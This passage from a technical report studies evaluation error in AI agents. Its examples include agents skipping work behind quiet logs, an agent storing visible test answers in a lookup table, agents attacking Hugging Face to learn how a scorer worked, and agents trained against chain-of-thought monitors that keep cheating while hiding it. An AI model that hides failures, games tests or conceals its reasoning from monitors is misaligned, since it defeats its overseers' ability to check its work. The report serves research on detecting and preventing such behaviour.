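In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for it. Default logging records only errors, so the log is empty both when NumPy installs correctly and when the agent skips it. Verbose logging also records successes, but the user dislikes its long output. The outcome is worth 1 if the agent stops after Python, 0 if it tries to install NumPy and fails, 6 if NumPy installs with default logging and 5 if it installs with verbose logging. If half of all attempts to install NumPy succeed, an attempt is worth 3 on average with default logging and 2.5 with verbose logging, compared with 1 for stopping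 after Python.

An evaluator who assigns probability p_D to a quiet success scores the quiet log at 1 + 5p_D. With p_D = 0.9, stopping scores 5.5, default logging 2.75 and verbose logging 2.5, so the agent skips the work and lets the evaluator assume that it succeeded. With p_D = 0.1, stopping scores 1.5, default logging 0.75 and verbose logging 2.5, so the agent chooses verbose logging and produces output that nobody wants. Stopping scores higher than verbose logging when p_D is above 0.3, and lower when it is below. Default logging never scores highest, because it produces the quiet log only when the installation succeeds, while stopping produces it every time.

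For the trusting evaluator, stopping raises the average overestimation from 0 to 4.5 and lowers the average underestimation from 0.25 to 0, compared with default logging.

### Learning with a model of the evaluator's view

The learning algorithm in these examples assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues also tested one that is given what the evaluator saw and believed. For any candidate goal R, it calculates how much the evaluator would expect the run behind each log to be worth, then uses those values to calculate the Bradley–Terry probability of each choice. It adjusts R until the predicted choices match the real ones. It then trains the agent on R itself, so the agent gains nothing from a hidden failure that the evaluator would have misread.

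The learners' feedback was a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of traces. The table compares the actions each learner's policy chose. Each experiment produced the same policy in all ten repetitions.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Naive learner | Belief-aware learner | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Discards errors | Discards errors | Normal logging |
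| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

The naive learner failed in all four cases, and the belief-aware learner found the best action in three. Lang and colleagues' theory explains its two NumPy successes, but they attribute its success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the feedback there did not determine the goal.

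These experiments show that modelling the evaluator can help when the model is exact and the task has only a few states. For an ordinary agent, the developer would need to know, for every log, how likely each evaluator thinks each trace that could have produced it is. People differ in these beliefs, and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a large software project. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features of a situation that affect its value. Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand do not transfer to open-ended agent tasks, and propose a game between an agent and a monitor instead.

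### Different goals, identical feedback

Even a perfect model of the evaluator can leave the goal undetermined. For example, when a log records a successful installation of both CUDA and the drivers, the agent may have used normal logging or discarded errors. The total is 11 in both cases, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, the feedback establishes only that they average 11. A goal that gives 1 to a success with normal logging and 21 to a success with discarded errors would lead the evaluator to make exactly the same choices, but an agent trained on that goal would always discard errors.

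Lang and colleagues describe the full set of such goals as ker B ∩ im Γ, which they call the ambiguity. The kernel ker B contains every change to the worth of traces that doesn't affect any of the evaluator's expectations, such as lowering one success by 10 and raising the other by 10. The image im Γ contains every assignment of worth that can arise from giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards along the trace. The ambiguity contains the changes that are in both sets. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback determines the worth of every trace, up to an added constant, exactly when the ambiguity contains only the zero change.

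By a similar calculation, a belief-aware learner can end up discarding errors in the first CUDA case. The evaluator there thinks a silent log is equally likely to come from stopping, worth 1, or from a hidden failure, worth −5, and so expects −2. The expectation would be the same if both were worth −2. Rewards for states can also produce these totals, given a matching change for runs that leave an entirely empty log. Under this alternative goal, a hidden failure, at −2, is better than a visible one, at −4, so the agent should hide its failures. This goal is the score that the naive learner recovered, and it fits the feedback perfectly even when the learner knows what the evaluator saw.

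The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because a learner can use the clear logs to resolve the unclear one. It can compare two visible failures, one with Python installed and one without, and find that installing Python is worth 1. It can then add 1 to the value of doing nothing, which it learns from an empty log, to get the value of stopping after Python. From that value, p_D and the evaluator's expectation for the quiet log, it can calculate the value of a quiet success.

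This deduction works only if the goal is a sum of rewards for states. If Python were worth more after a clean run than after a failed one, comparing two failures would not give the value of stopping. In this report's notation, R can be any function of the trace, so im Γ places no restriction on it. Lang and colleagues prove that if observations are deterministic and at least two traces look the same, ker B contains a nonzero element. So when the goal has no known structure, some ambiguity always remains under these conditions.

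The restriction to sums of rewards may also explain a discrepancy in the experiments. When Lang and colleagues varied the settings of the NumPy task, the naive learner used verbose logging in four cases where their formula predicted it would stop. The learner could only assign rewards to states, and no such assignment exactly reproduces the evaluator's scores in this task.

Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, the error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the assumed belief, but the constant can be large when the situation is close to an ambiguous one. If there is ambiguity, a better model of the evaluator does not guarantee improvement. In one of their examples, some goals that fit the feedback lead to policies even worse than the one that maximises J_obs.

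### Correct feedback and honest answers

The agent in the terminal example knows whether the installation failed, so the evaluator could ask it. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about facts hidden from the person asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) formally defines the problem and proves a limit on solving it through feedback.

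An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most likely given its own model of the world. For example, a football referee may rely on a linesman who is right 99% of the time. When the linesman is wrong, the referee's call is honest but not truthful.

Developers usually can't read an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward correct answers to questions they can check. Friedl and colleagues show that this is a reasonable start. If an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to identify the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The difficulty is with questions that nobody can check.

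Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that judges whether a piece of code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. Two rules fit this data equally well: report whether the code is correct, or report what the engineer would say about it. Later the agent receives code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. An agent that follows the first rule reports the bug, while one that follows the second calls the code correct because the engineer would. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator.

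The inequality at the start of this section can't be used to detect the problem during training, because J_obs equals J for both agents and so neither has any evaluation error. The error appears only on new tasks, where the engineer's verdict differs from the truth.

Friedl and colleagues prove this in two steps. First, suppose two goals require the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour in some other situation. An agent that competently pursues the second goal everywhere is then also optimal for the first goal throughout training, so a training method that may produce any agent with optimal training behaviour may produce this one. Second, they show that honest reporting and agreement with the evaluator are two such goals if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere.

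The theorem has these premises:

- The feedback depends only on the agent's answers and on facts that the developers can observe.
- The evaluator gives its best guess, which is always right on the training distributions and sometimes wrong on another.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that behave optimally in training, so that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.
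- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
- The agent is not mistaken about what it observes.

Friedl and colleagues note that an advanced system might not share its developers' concepts. It would then be unclear what counts as an honest answer to some questions, which would make the problem harder than the theorem assumes.

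If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, the result can be stronger. Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain kind of bug in 70% of the programs that contain it, and the agent always recognises the bug. Calling such a program correct earns the reward in 70% of cases and calling it incorrect earns it in 30%, so every agent that maximises the reward gives the dishonest answer. Friedl and colleagues call these mistakes learnable, meaning that the agent's best prediction of the verdict differs from its best prediction of the truth. If the engineer overlooked the bug in only 30% of cases, at random, the honest answer would still earn more. The stronger result also requires other conditions, including that the agent's answer affects the world only through its reward.

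In economics, a forecaster paid under a proper scoring rule maximises the expected payment by reporting the probabilities he or she believes. Friedl and colleagues explain that this is not enough to train an honest agent, because a scoring rule assumes that the forecaster wants the payment, and it pays for each forecast. Training has to produce an agent that stays honest after deployment, when its answers are not rewarded and nobody can check them.

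According to the paper's abstract, the result rules out any training strategy that depends only on behaviour and guarantees an honest agent. The formal theorem is narrower because it assumes that the training algorithm is indifferent among the rules that fit the data. Real training algorithms probably favour some of these rules over others, such as those a network learns more easily. If developers could establish that their algorithm favours honest reporting over predicting the evaluator, the theorem would not apply. But they could not establish this from the training score, which is the same for both kinds of agent.

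The theorem shows that an evaluation simulator may emerge, but not how likely this is. In practice, training on correct labels could produce an honest agent every time. Developers who want more assurance need evidence beyond the agent's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings.

Developers can also check more of the agent's answers, for example by planting subtle bugs in working code so that they know the right answer even when the engineer does not. An agent that predicts only the engineer's verdict would then lose reward when the engineer misses a planted bug. But an agent could avoid this loss by predicting whether code will pass both the engineer's review and a check against the list of planted bugs, and it would still approve code with a bug that both miss.

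## How far the score and the goal separate under optimisation

When developers optimise a score, the true worth they lose depends on how hard they optimise and on how the evaluation errors relate to true worth. Errors unrelated to a run's quality may do little harm.

### Selection on a noisy score

Suppose the true worth R of a run follows a standard normal distribution. The score is S = R + X, where X is an error with the same distribution, independent of R. A program draws 16 runs and keeps the one with the highest score.

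The variances add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 independent standard normal values averages about 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. R and X have the same distribution and contribute to S in the same way, so each accounts on average for half of any total:

E[R | S = s] = E[X | S = s] = s/2

On average, selection therefore raises the winner's score, J_obs, from 0 to 2.50, but its true value, J, only from 0 to 1.25. The other 1.25 of the score is evaluation error due to luck, which averaged 0 before selection.

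With 1,000 runs instead of 16, the winning run has an average score of 4.58 and an average worth of 2.29. If the error has variance v, the winner's average worth is its average score divided by 1 + v. With a variance of 9, the best of 16 runs averages a score of 5.58 and a worth of 0.56. Even then, drawing more runs keeps raising the winner's average worth. Over-optimisation requires the worth to stop rising, so a widening gap between score and worth is not enough to establish it.

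Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if worth follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at KL divergence K from the original can gain at most σ√(2K) in worth. For the best of 16 runs, K is at most 1.84, so the limit is 1.92σ. Selecting the best run by a perfect score would gain 1.77σ, while selecting by the noisy score gains 1.25σ.

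### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of selection.

For example, suppose worth is standard normal as before, but the error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x². A developer accepts only runs that score above a threshold. The table shows the average worth of the accepted runs with this error and with a standard normal error.

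| Threshold | Average worth, normal error | Average worth, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.02 |

With the normal error, fewer than one run in a trillion scores above 10, and those that do have both high worth and a large error. With the heavy-tailed error, about one run in a hundred scores above 10, nearly always because the error alone is large enough, so the accepted runs are hardly better than runs picked at random.

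Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their theorem assumes that error and worth are independent and that error has a sufficiently heavier tail than worth. Under these assumptions, the average worth returns to that of the original policy but does not fall below it.

Developers often penalise KL divergence to keep a policy close to the original, but this does not prevent the problem. In the example, a policy could raise the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one run in a million to one in 200. Its average score would rise by about 10, while its true worth would stay the same. The KL divergence would be about 0.04, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two runs. The earlier inequality between evaluation error and KL divergence does not apply here, because it requires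 a finite range of errors.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to check whether they have heavy tails. The larger model's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but the evidence was ambiguous on random strings of tokens. The researchers also searched for inputs with extreme scores. The highest-scoring input they found was about 1.9 above the chat model's average, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it in 1% of replies would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only 0.02.

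These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although the tests measured scores, not errors. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by using a score with a fixed range, such as a pass rate, which lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier coding example, though, true worth fell from 0.62 to 0.27 under such a score. The errors there were largest for the worst traces, so they were not independent of worth.

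### When errors depend on worth

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of worth, and worth has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise true worth without limit. Without independence this can fail, even if the error averages zero at every level of worth. Suppose worth is standard normal and scores are exact, except that runs with a worth between −1 and 1 have a normal scoring error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middling runs, when they have large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average worth as 0. It is actually 1, because middling runs with a worth close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but their conclusion that the gains stop still holds.

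Dependence may explain why real reward models lead to over-optimisation even though their tails look light. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest one way this dependence could arise. Early in training, high scores correlate with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone. Wahi's optimiser, which filled an agent's explanations with the judge's keywords, is an example of this.

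### Measured over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how true performance changes as optimisation of a reward model continues. They could not measure human satisfaction directly at every step, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of a human. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell.

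Aouad and colleagues looked for a law relating the curve to the amount of preference data but did not find a clear one. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across the different numbers of replies.

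This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between √(log M) and log M was not statistically significant for this proxy, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with error-free labels.

Either form implies slow progress, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4. The theory also suggests letting the KL divergence grow in line with log M, so each additional unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Developers who allow more divergence than that risk over-optimising the proxy.

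These experiments used single replies, simulated preferences, and either selection or an idealised form of training. An agent that can alter files or call tools may find errors in the score that would not appear in any set of sampled replies. The theory also assumes that each reply's value is independent of the others, so it cannot represent a single exploit that works on many tasks.

The effect of model size is less clear. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier work in which larger reward models gave better gold scores, while policy size had little effect in the two sizes tested. It also cites experiments in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than less capable ones.

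*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a more general version of this rise and fall. However little information designers convey about the true reward, some proxy exists that improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. But unless the designers convey an astronomical amount of information, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe. Goldilocks' Law does not guarantee that developers will find a useful proxy or recognise when to stop optimising.

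### Effort moves to what the score measures

An agent can also do worse on the true goal even when its score has no random error. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. In 1992, George Baker showed that incentive contracts distort behaviour when the performance measure correlates imperfectly with the employer's goal.

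Suppose a coding agent divides one unit of effort between passing tests and keeping the code maintainable. Each yields a quality equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the user values both equally:

W = √e₁ + √e₂, with e₁ + e₂ = 1

W is highest, at 1.41, when the agent splits its effort equally. If the score counts only tests, the agent puts all its effort into them, which raises the score from 0.71 to 1 but lowers W to 1.

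Suppose the agent gives weight m₁ to tests and m₂ to maintainability. Its weighted score is highest when moving a little effort from one task to the other gains nothing, so m₁/√e₁ = m₂/√e₂. Effort on each task is therefore proportional to the square of its weight. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on tests, and W is 1.34. Halving one weight leaves the user with a result only about 5% below the best possible.

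With more tasks, the same calculation gives

W / W_best = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the agent's weights and the user's, drawn as arrows with one coordinate per task. Multiplying all the agent's weights by the same number changes nothing. For the score that counts only tests, the angle is 45 degrees and the cosine is 0.71.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this kind of model to AI agents. Their model makes the following assumptions:

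- Quality has at least two dimensions, and the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than exist.
- The agent responds to the evaluation and has a limited budget of effort.
- The quality of each dimension depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns.
- The designers' objective is a weighted sum of the qualities.
- The agent behaves as if it maximised a mixture of the score and that objective.
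- With T tools, there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, because a share α of the pairs of tools must also work well together.

Let wᵢ be the true weight of dimension i, rᵢ its weight in the score, and λ, between 0 and 1, the extent to which the score drives the agent's behaviour. The agent's effective weight is then λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one. From this, Wang and Huang prove that the agent never spends more effort on an unmeasured dimension than the designers would want, and usually spends less. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation and grows without bound as agents gain tools.

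### Is hacking inevitable, and do more tools make it worse?

The mathematics does not support the claim in this general form. A single score proportional to W is a finite, one-dimensional evaluation, yet it causes no distortion because it gives the agent's weights the right proportions. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that one score leaves every other direction in the space of qualities uncontrolled, but an agent with this score needs no other direction. Their proof excludes this case by assuming that unmeasured dimensions have no weight in the score.

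Developers with a latent objective can't build such a perfect score, so some distortion is still likely in practice. The amount depends on the score's weights, which the number of dimensions does not determine. Effort can also improve two dimensions at once. If careful reasoning improves both test results and maintainability, rewarding test results will support some of the unmeasured work, as Wang and Huang acknowledge.

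The argument about tools also has a gap, because it relies on the distortion growing as the evaluation covers a smaller share of the dimensions. The first theorem is cited for this but does not show it. The claim fails in the model's extreme case, where the evaluation measures nothing. Every effective weight is then (1 − λ)wᵢ, so the proportions are right and there is no distortion.

The table assumes that all dimensions matter equally, quality is again the square root of effort, and every pair of tools interacts. The evaluation covers one dimension per tool and gives that dimension its true weight. The table shows how far W falls short of its best value for an agent driven half by the score and for one driven only by the score (the model's limiting case).

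| Tools | Dimensions | Share measured | Shortfall, λ = 0.5 | Shortfall, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 3.8% | 18% |
| 10 | 55 | 18% | 4.9% | 57% |
| 20 | 210 | 9.5% | 3.4% | 69% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 86% |

Adding tools increases the shortfall for the agent that responds only to the score. For the other agent, the shortfall rises and then almost disappears, because with 100 tools nearly every dimension is unmeasured and the agent divides most of its effort among the unmeasured dimensions in the right proportions. A larger reward for each measured dimension would increase this shortfall, so the effect of adding tools depends on how strongly the score influences the agent.

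Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index that developers could calculate before deployment: the effective weight of a dimension divided by its true weight. They claim that a measured dimension gets too little effort if its index is below 1. In the two-task example, suppose the score gives tests a weight of 0.8 and λ is 0.5. The index is then 0.9 for tests and 0.5 for maintainability, yet the agent spends 76% of its effort on tests instead of the ideal 50%. Developers must compare the indices with each other to predict the direction of distortion.

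The paper contains no experiments, but it predicts that the same model will neglect unmeasured qualities more when it has more tools. Testing this would require varying the number of tools while holding the tasks and the reward fixed.

### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a visible score can separate from a broader one in long coding tasks. The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and a visible test suite in which each test checks one feature. A second suite, which the agent never sees, combines the features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the held-out tests include queries that do both. The benchmark's main measure is

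gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The held-out tests stand in for the latent objective, so the gap is an estimate of the evaluation error.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their results on held-out tests differed widely. Models with lower scores on a general knowledge benchmark had larger gaps between visible and held-out results. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies tested. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

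In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it used an existing compiler to work out the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a table of 2,900 lines. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

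Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call this difference in pass rates a "reward hacking gap", but say this agent was not deliberately hacking.

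A program written without any attempt to exploit the tests would also have a gap if it were imperfect. If each feature works in 90% of cases, independently, a test that needs three features will pass only 73% of the time, a gap of 17 points. The gap is therefore a better measure of how much the visible score overstates the work than of why. Ordinary errors may also explain why weaker models do worse here, since a weak model can pass the simple tests without being able to build the whole system. In some earlier experiments, more capable agents did more damage, perhaps because exploiting a flawed reward in a game or simulation itself takes skill.

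More search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. Adding harder tests, which combined features, to the visible suite cut the gap on one database task from 35 to 9 points but raised the gap on the C compiler by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but not the signal it needs, and can backfire when the combinations are too difficult for it.

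They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. This gap of 14.5 points was much smaller than the median of 55 points for autonomous agents using one of the search strategies. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. Its developer had tested it on more than 900 C programs, but that collection did not test whether a compiler rejects invalid code.

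### Hacking rates and the effect of self-critique

An appendix to *SpecBench* contains an earlier study by the same team on two other benchmarks. In both, an agent spends 100 steps improving code against a public metric, and a private metric measures whether the improvement carries over to a more realistic setting.

- Kernel-Bench has 43 programs for graphics processors. The public metric is how much faster the program runs alone. The private metric is how much faster whole AI models train when they use it.
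- ALE-Bench supplies ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing. The public metric uses a few test cases and the private metric uses the full set.

The hacking rate is the share of optimisations that improve the public metric without improving the private one. The hacking gap is the public improvement minus the private improvement, each relative to starting performance. An optimisation that makes a program run 1.8 times as fast on its own but does not change training speed counts towards the hacking rate and has a gap of 0.8.

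| Model | Kernel-Bench rate | Kernel-Bench gap | ALE-Bench rate | ALE-Bench gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% | 1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% | 0.83 |

The ranking of the models by hacking rate is exactly reversed between the two benchmarks, so neither rate is a stable trait of a model. GPT-5.1-Codex has the lowest rate on Kernel-Bench but the largest gap, so its individual failures were larger. The ALE-Bench figures are uncertain, with a reported spread of ±19 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro's rate.

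The Kernel-Bench rate probably includes some honest work. If a program accounts for 1% of training time, making it twice as fast cuts training time by only half a percent, and a small measurement error could hide the gain. The label also depends on what the developer wanted, since a faster program may be useful elsewhere.

On Kernel-Bench, a larger share of tasks showed a public improvement than a private one, and the gap grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100.

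Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce hacking with a self-critique step. The model read the history of its changes and scores, then judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, the program added a warning to later prompts. The critique ran either with a fixed probability after each step or whenever the public metric reached a new best. The table shows the hacking rate across the three models.

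| When the critique runs | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| At each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Running the critique after 15% of steps lowered the Kernel-Bench rate by 17 points, but running it slightly less or more often did not help. Such a narrow optimum has no obvious explanation, so part of the improvement may be chance. The version that worked best on Kernel-Bench was the worst on ALE-Bench, though the ALE-Bench results come from only ten problems. In every version the program still chose candidates by the public metric, so a model that recognised an exploit could advise against it but could not lower the exploit's score.

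### The scorer as an object of study

The evaluator stays fixed in all these experiments. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a complete proof, that beyond some level of capability an agent will spend effort on weakening the evaluation as well as on the tasks it measures.

An incident in July 2026 is evidence that agents can direct their effort at the scorer. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, warns that its data did not capture all the relevant activity and that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

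## Scoring the agent's written reasoning

An agent's commands and file changes seldom show why it acted. METR could suggest a motive for the attack on Hugging Face because it examined the agents' written reasoning as well as their behaviour. Reasoning models write this text, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. It can contain evidence of intent that appears nowhere else in the trace, but it may be unreliable because the agent writes it.

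Developers can read the agent's written reasoning without scoring it. A monitor reports suspicious runs to people, while the training score depends only on what the agent did. If the monitor's verdict also affects the score, training changes the written reasoning along with the behaviour, and the reasoning becomes weaker evidence about that behaviour.

### What a monitor can learn from reasoning

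OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is hacking its reward. The text need not describe everything that happened inside the model. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating reasoning must appear in a form the monitor can read.

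A monitor can fail to predict an agent's behaviour because the text lacks the necessary information or because the monitor can't interpret the text. For example, a monitor that can process only English will miss a plan written in French. Developers may not know which problem caused a failure, whereas accurate predictions show that the text contains the information and the monitor can interpret it.

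There are reasons to expect unscored reasoning to be informative. Training favours reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers, so the text should contain thinking that the model uses. And because the text itself is unscored, training doesn't directly reward the model for leaving anything out.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) tested this on what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. While training on coding tasks, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the tests skip themselves. Once the researchers knew about these hacks, they could find each use with a simple text search and check how many a monitor had caught.

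The monitors were ordinary language models prompted to look for cheating. Recall is the share of hacks that a monitor flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that the text search confirmed.

| Monitor | What it saw | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Full trace, including reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
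| GPT-4o-mini | Full trace, including reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Adding the reasoning cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%, even though GPT-4o was weaker than the agent. The precision figures are probably too low, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating and the text search recognised only two kinds. The recall figures apply only to hacks common enough for people to notice. Nobody knows how many rarer hacks the monitor missed, although the researchers found few by other means. Baker and colleagues also report that these monitors were worse at finding simple tricks that exploit a reward model's bias toward certain formats or phrases, perhaps because an agent can use such tricks without reasoning about them.

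OpenAI later compared monitoring a model's reasoning with monitoring only its actions and outputs in 24 environments. Reading the reasoning was substantially more effective in almost all of them, and models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But models were very hard to monitor in one task that tested whether they reveal that they are trying to please the user.

### Putting the monitor's verdict in the reward

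Baker and colleagues then tested what happens when the agent trains on the monitor's verdict. They used a less advanced agent that could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. A program labelled a run as cheating if the code passed all the tests as edited but failed at least one of the original tests. The monitor read only the agent's reasoning.

They first trained a baseline agent only to pass the tests. It cheated more and more, and halfway through training the monitor caught nearly all the cheating. For a second agent, the score was in effect

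R_obs = T · (1 − M)

where T is 1 if the tests pass and M is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning. A cheating run that the monitor flags scores 0. The agent can raise this to 1 by solving the task properly or by cheating without a flag, and the score is the same either way.

The second agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero.

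A developer can therefore be worse off even when cheating becomes less common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baseline agent cheats in 60% of runs and the monitor catches 95% of those. If the developer discards every flagged run, about 7% of the remaining runs involve cheating. Training on the monitor's verdict then reduces cheating to 30% of runs, but the monitor now catches only 2% of those. Nearly 30% of the runs the developer keeps now involve cheating.

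Baker and colleagues also tried this kind of filtering. Each agent attempted a task up to 32 times, until the monitor accepted a run. Early in training, the agent trained on the monitor's verdict produced more genuine solutions than the baseline agent, with no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among its accepted runs, while the baseline agent's rate stayed low. The drawback of filtering was that by the middle of training, the baseline agent often failed to produce an acceptable run in 32 attempts. A developer can at least see those failures, but could mistake an accepted cheat for a success.

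This experiment made concealment easier than it would often be. A monitor that also read the agent's actions could have noticed the edited tests, and more complex hacks may be hard to carry out without open reasoning. However, Baker and colleagues expect more capable models to need less written reasoning for the same task.

### The same low score for different behaviour

After training against a monitor, a developer may take a low monitor score as a sign of success. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, tested whether that inference is justified. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on short Python problems. The reward depended on one visible test per problem, and the usual exploit was to write code that returned the answer to that test. Two hidden tests per problem checked whether the code worked more generally.

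The study used three monitors in training. One was a probe on the model's internal activations. The other two measured how early the model settled on its answer, since an agent that copies a test's expected result can settle on it almost at once. Both cut off the reasoning at one or five points, made the model answer immediately, and checked how often that answer matched its final one.

Before using a monitor in training, Zhou and Tao tested it on 256 stored runs from an agent trained without a monitor. They report AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen hacking run higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A monitor that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. A language model that judged the text reached only 0.505, so they did not use it in training. They then used each of the other monitors in three training runs that differed only in random seed. The hacking share is the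 proportion of final outputs that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

| Monitor in training | AUROC before training | Monitor score after training | Hacking share in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98% (one run) |
| Activation probe | 0.775 | Near zero | 95%, 96%, 97% |
| Early answer, five cuts | 0.751 | Median of 0 in every run | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Early answer, one cut | 0.732 | Median of 0 in every run | 9%, 13%, 93% |

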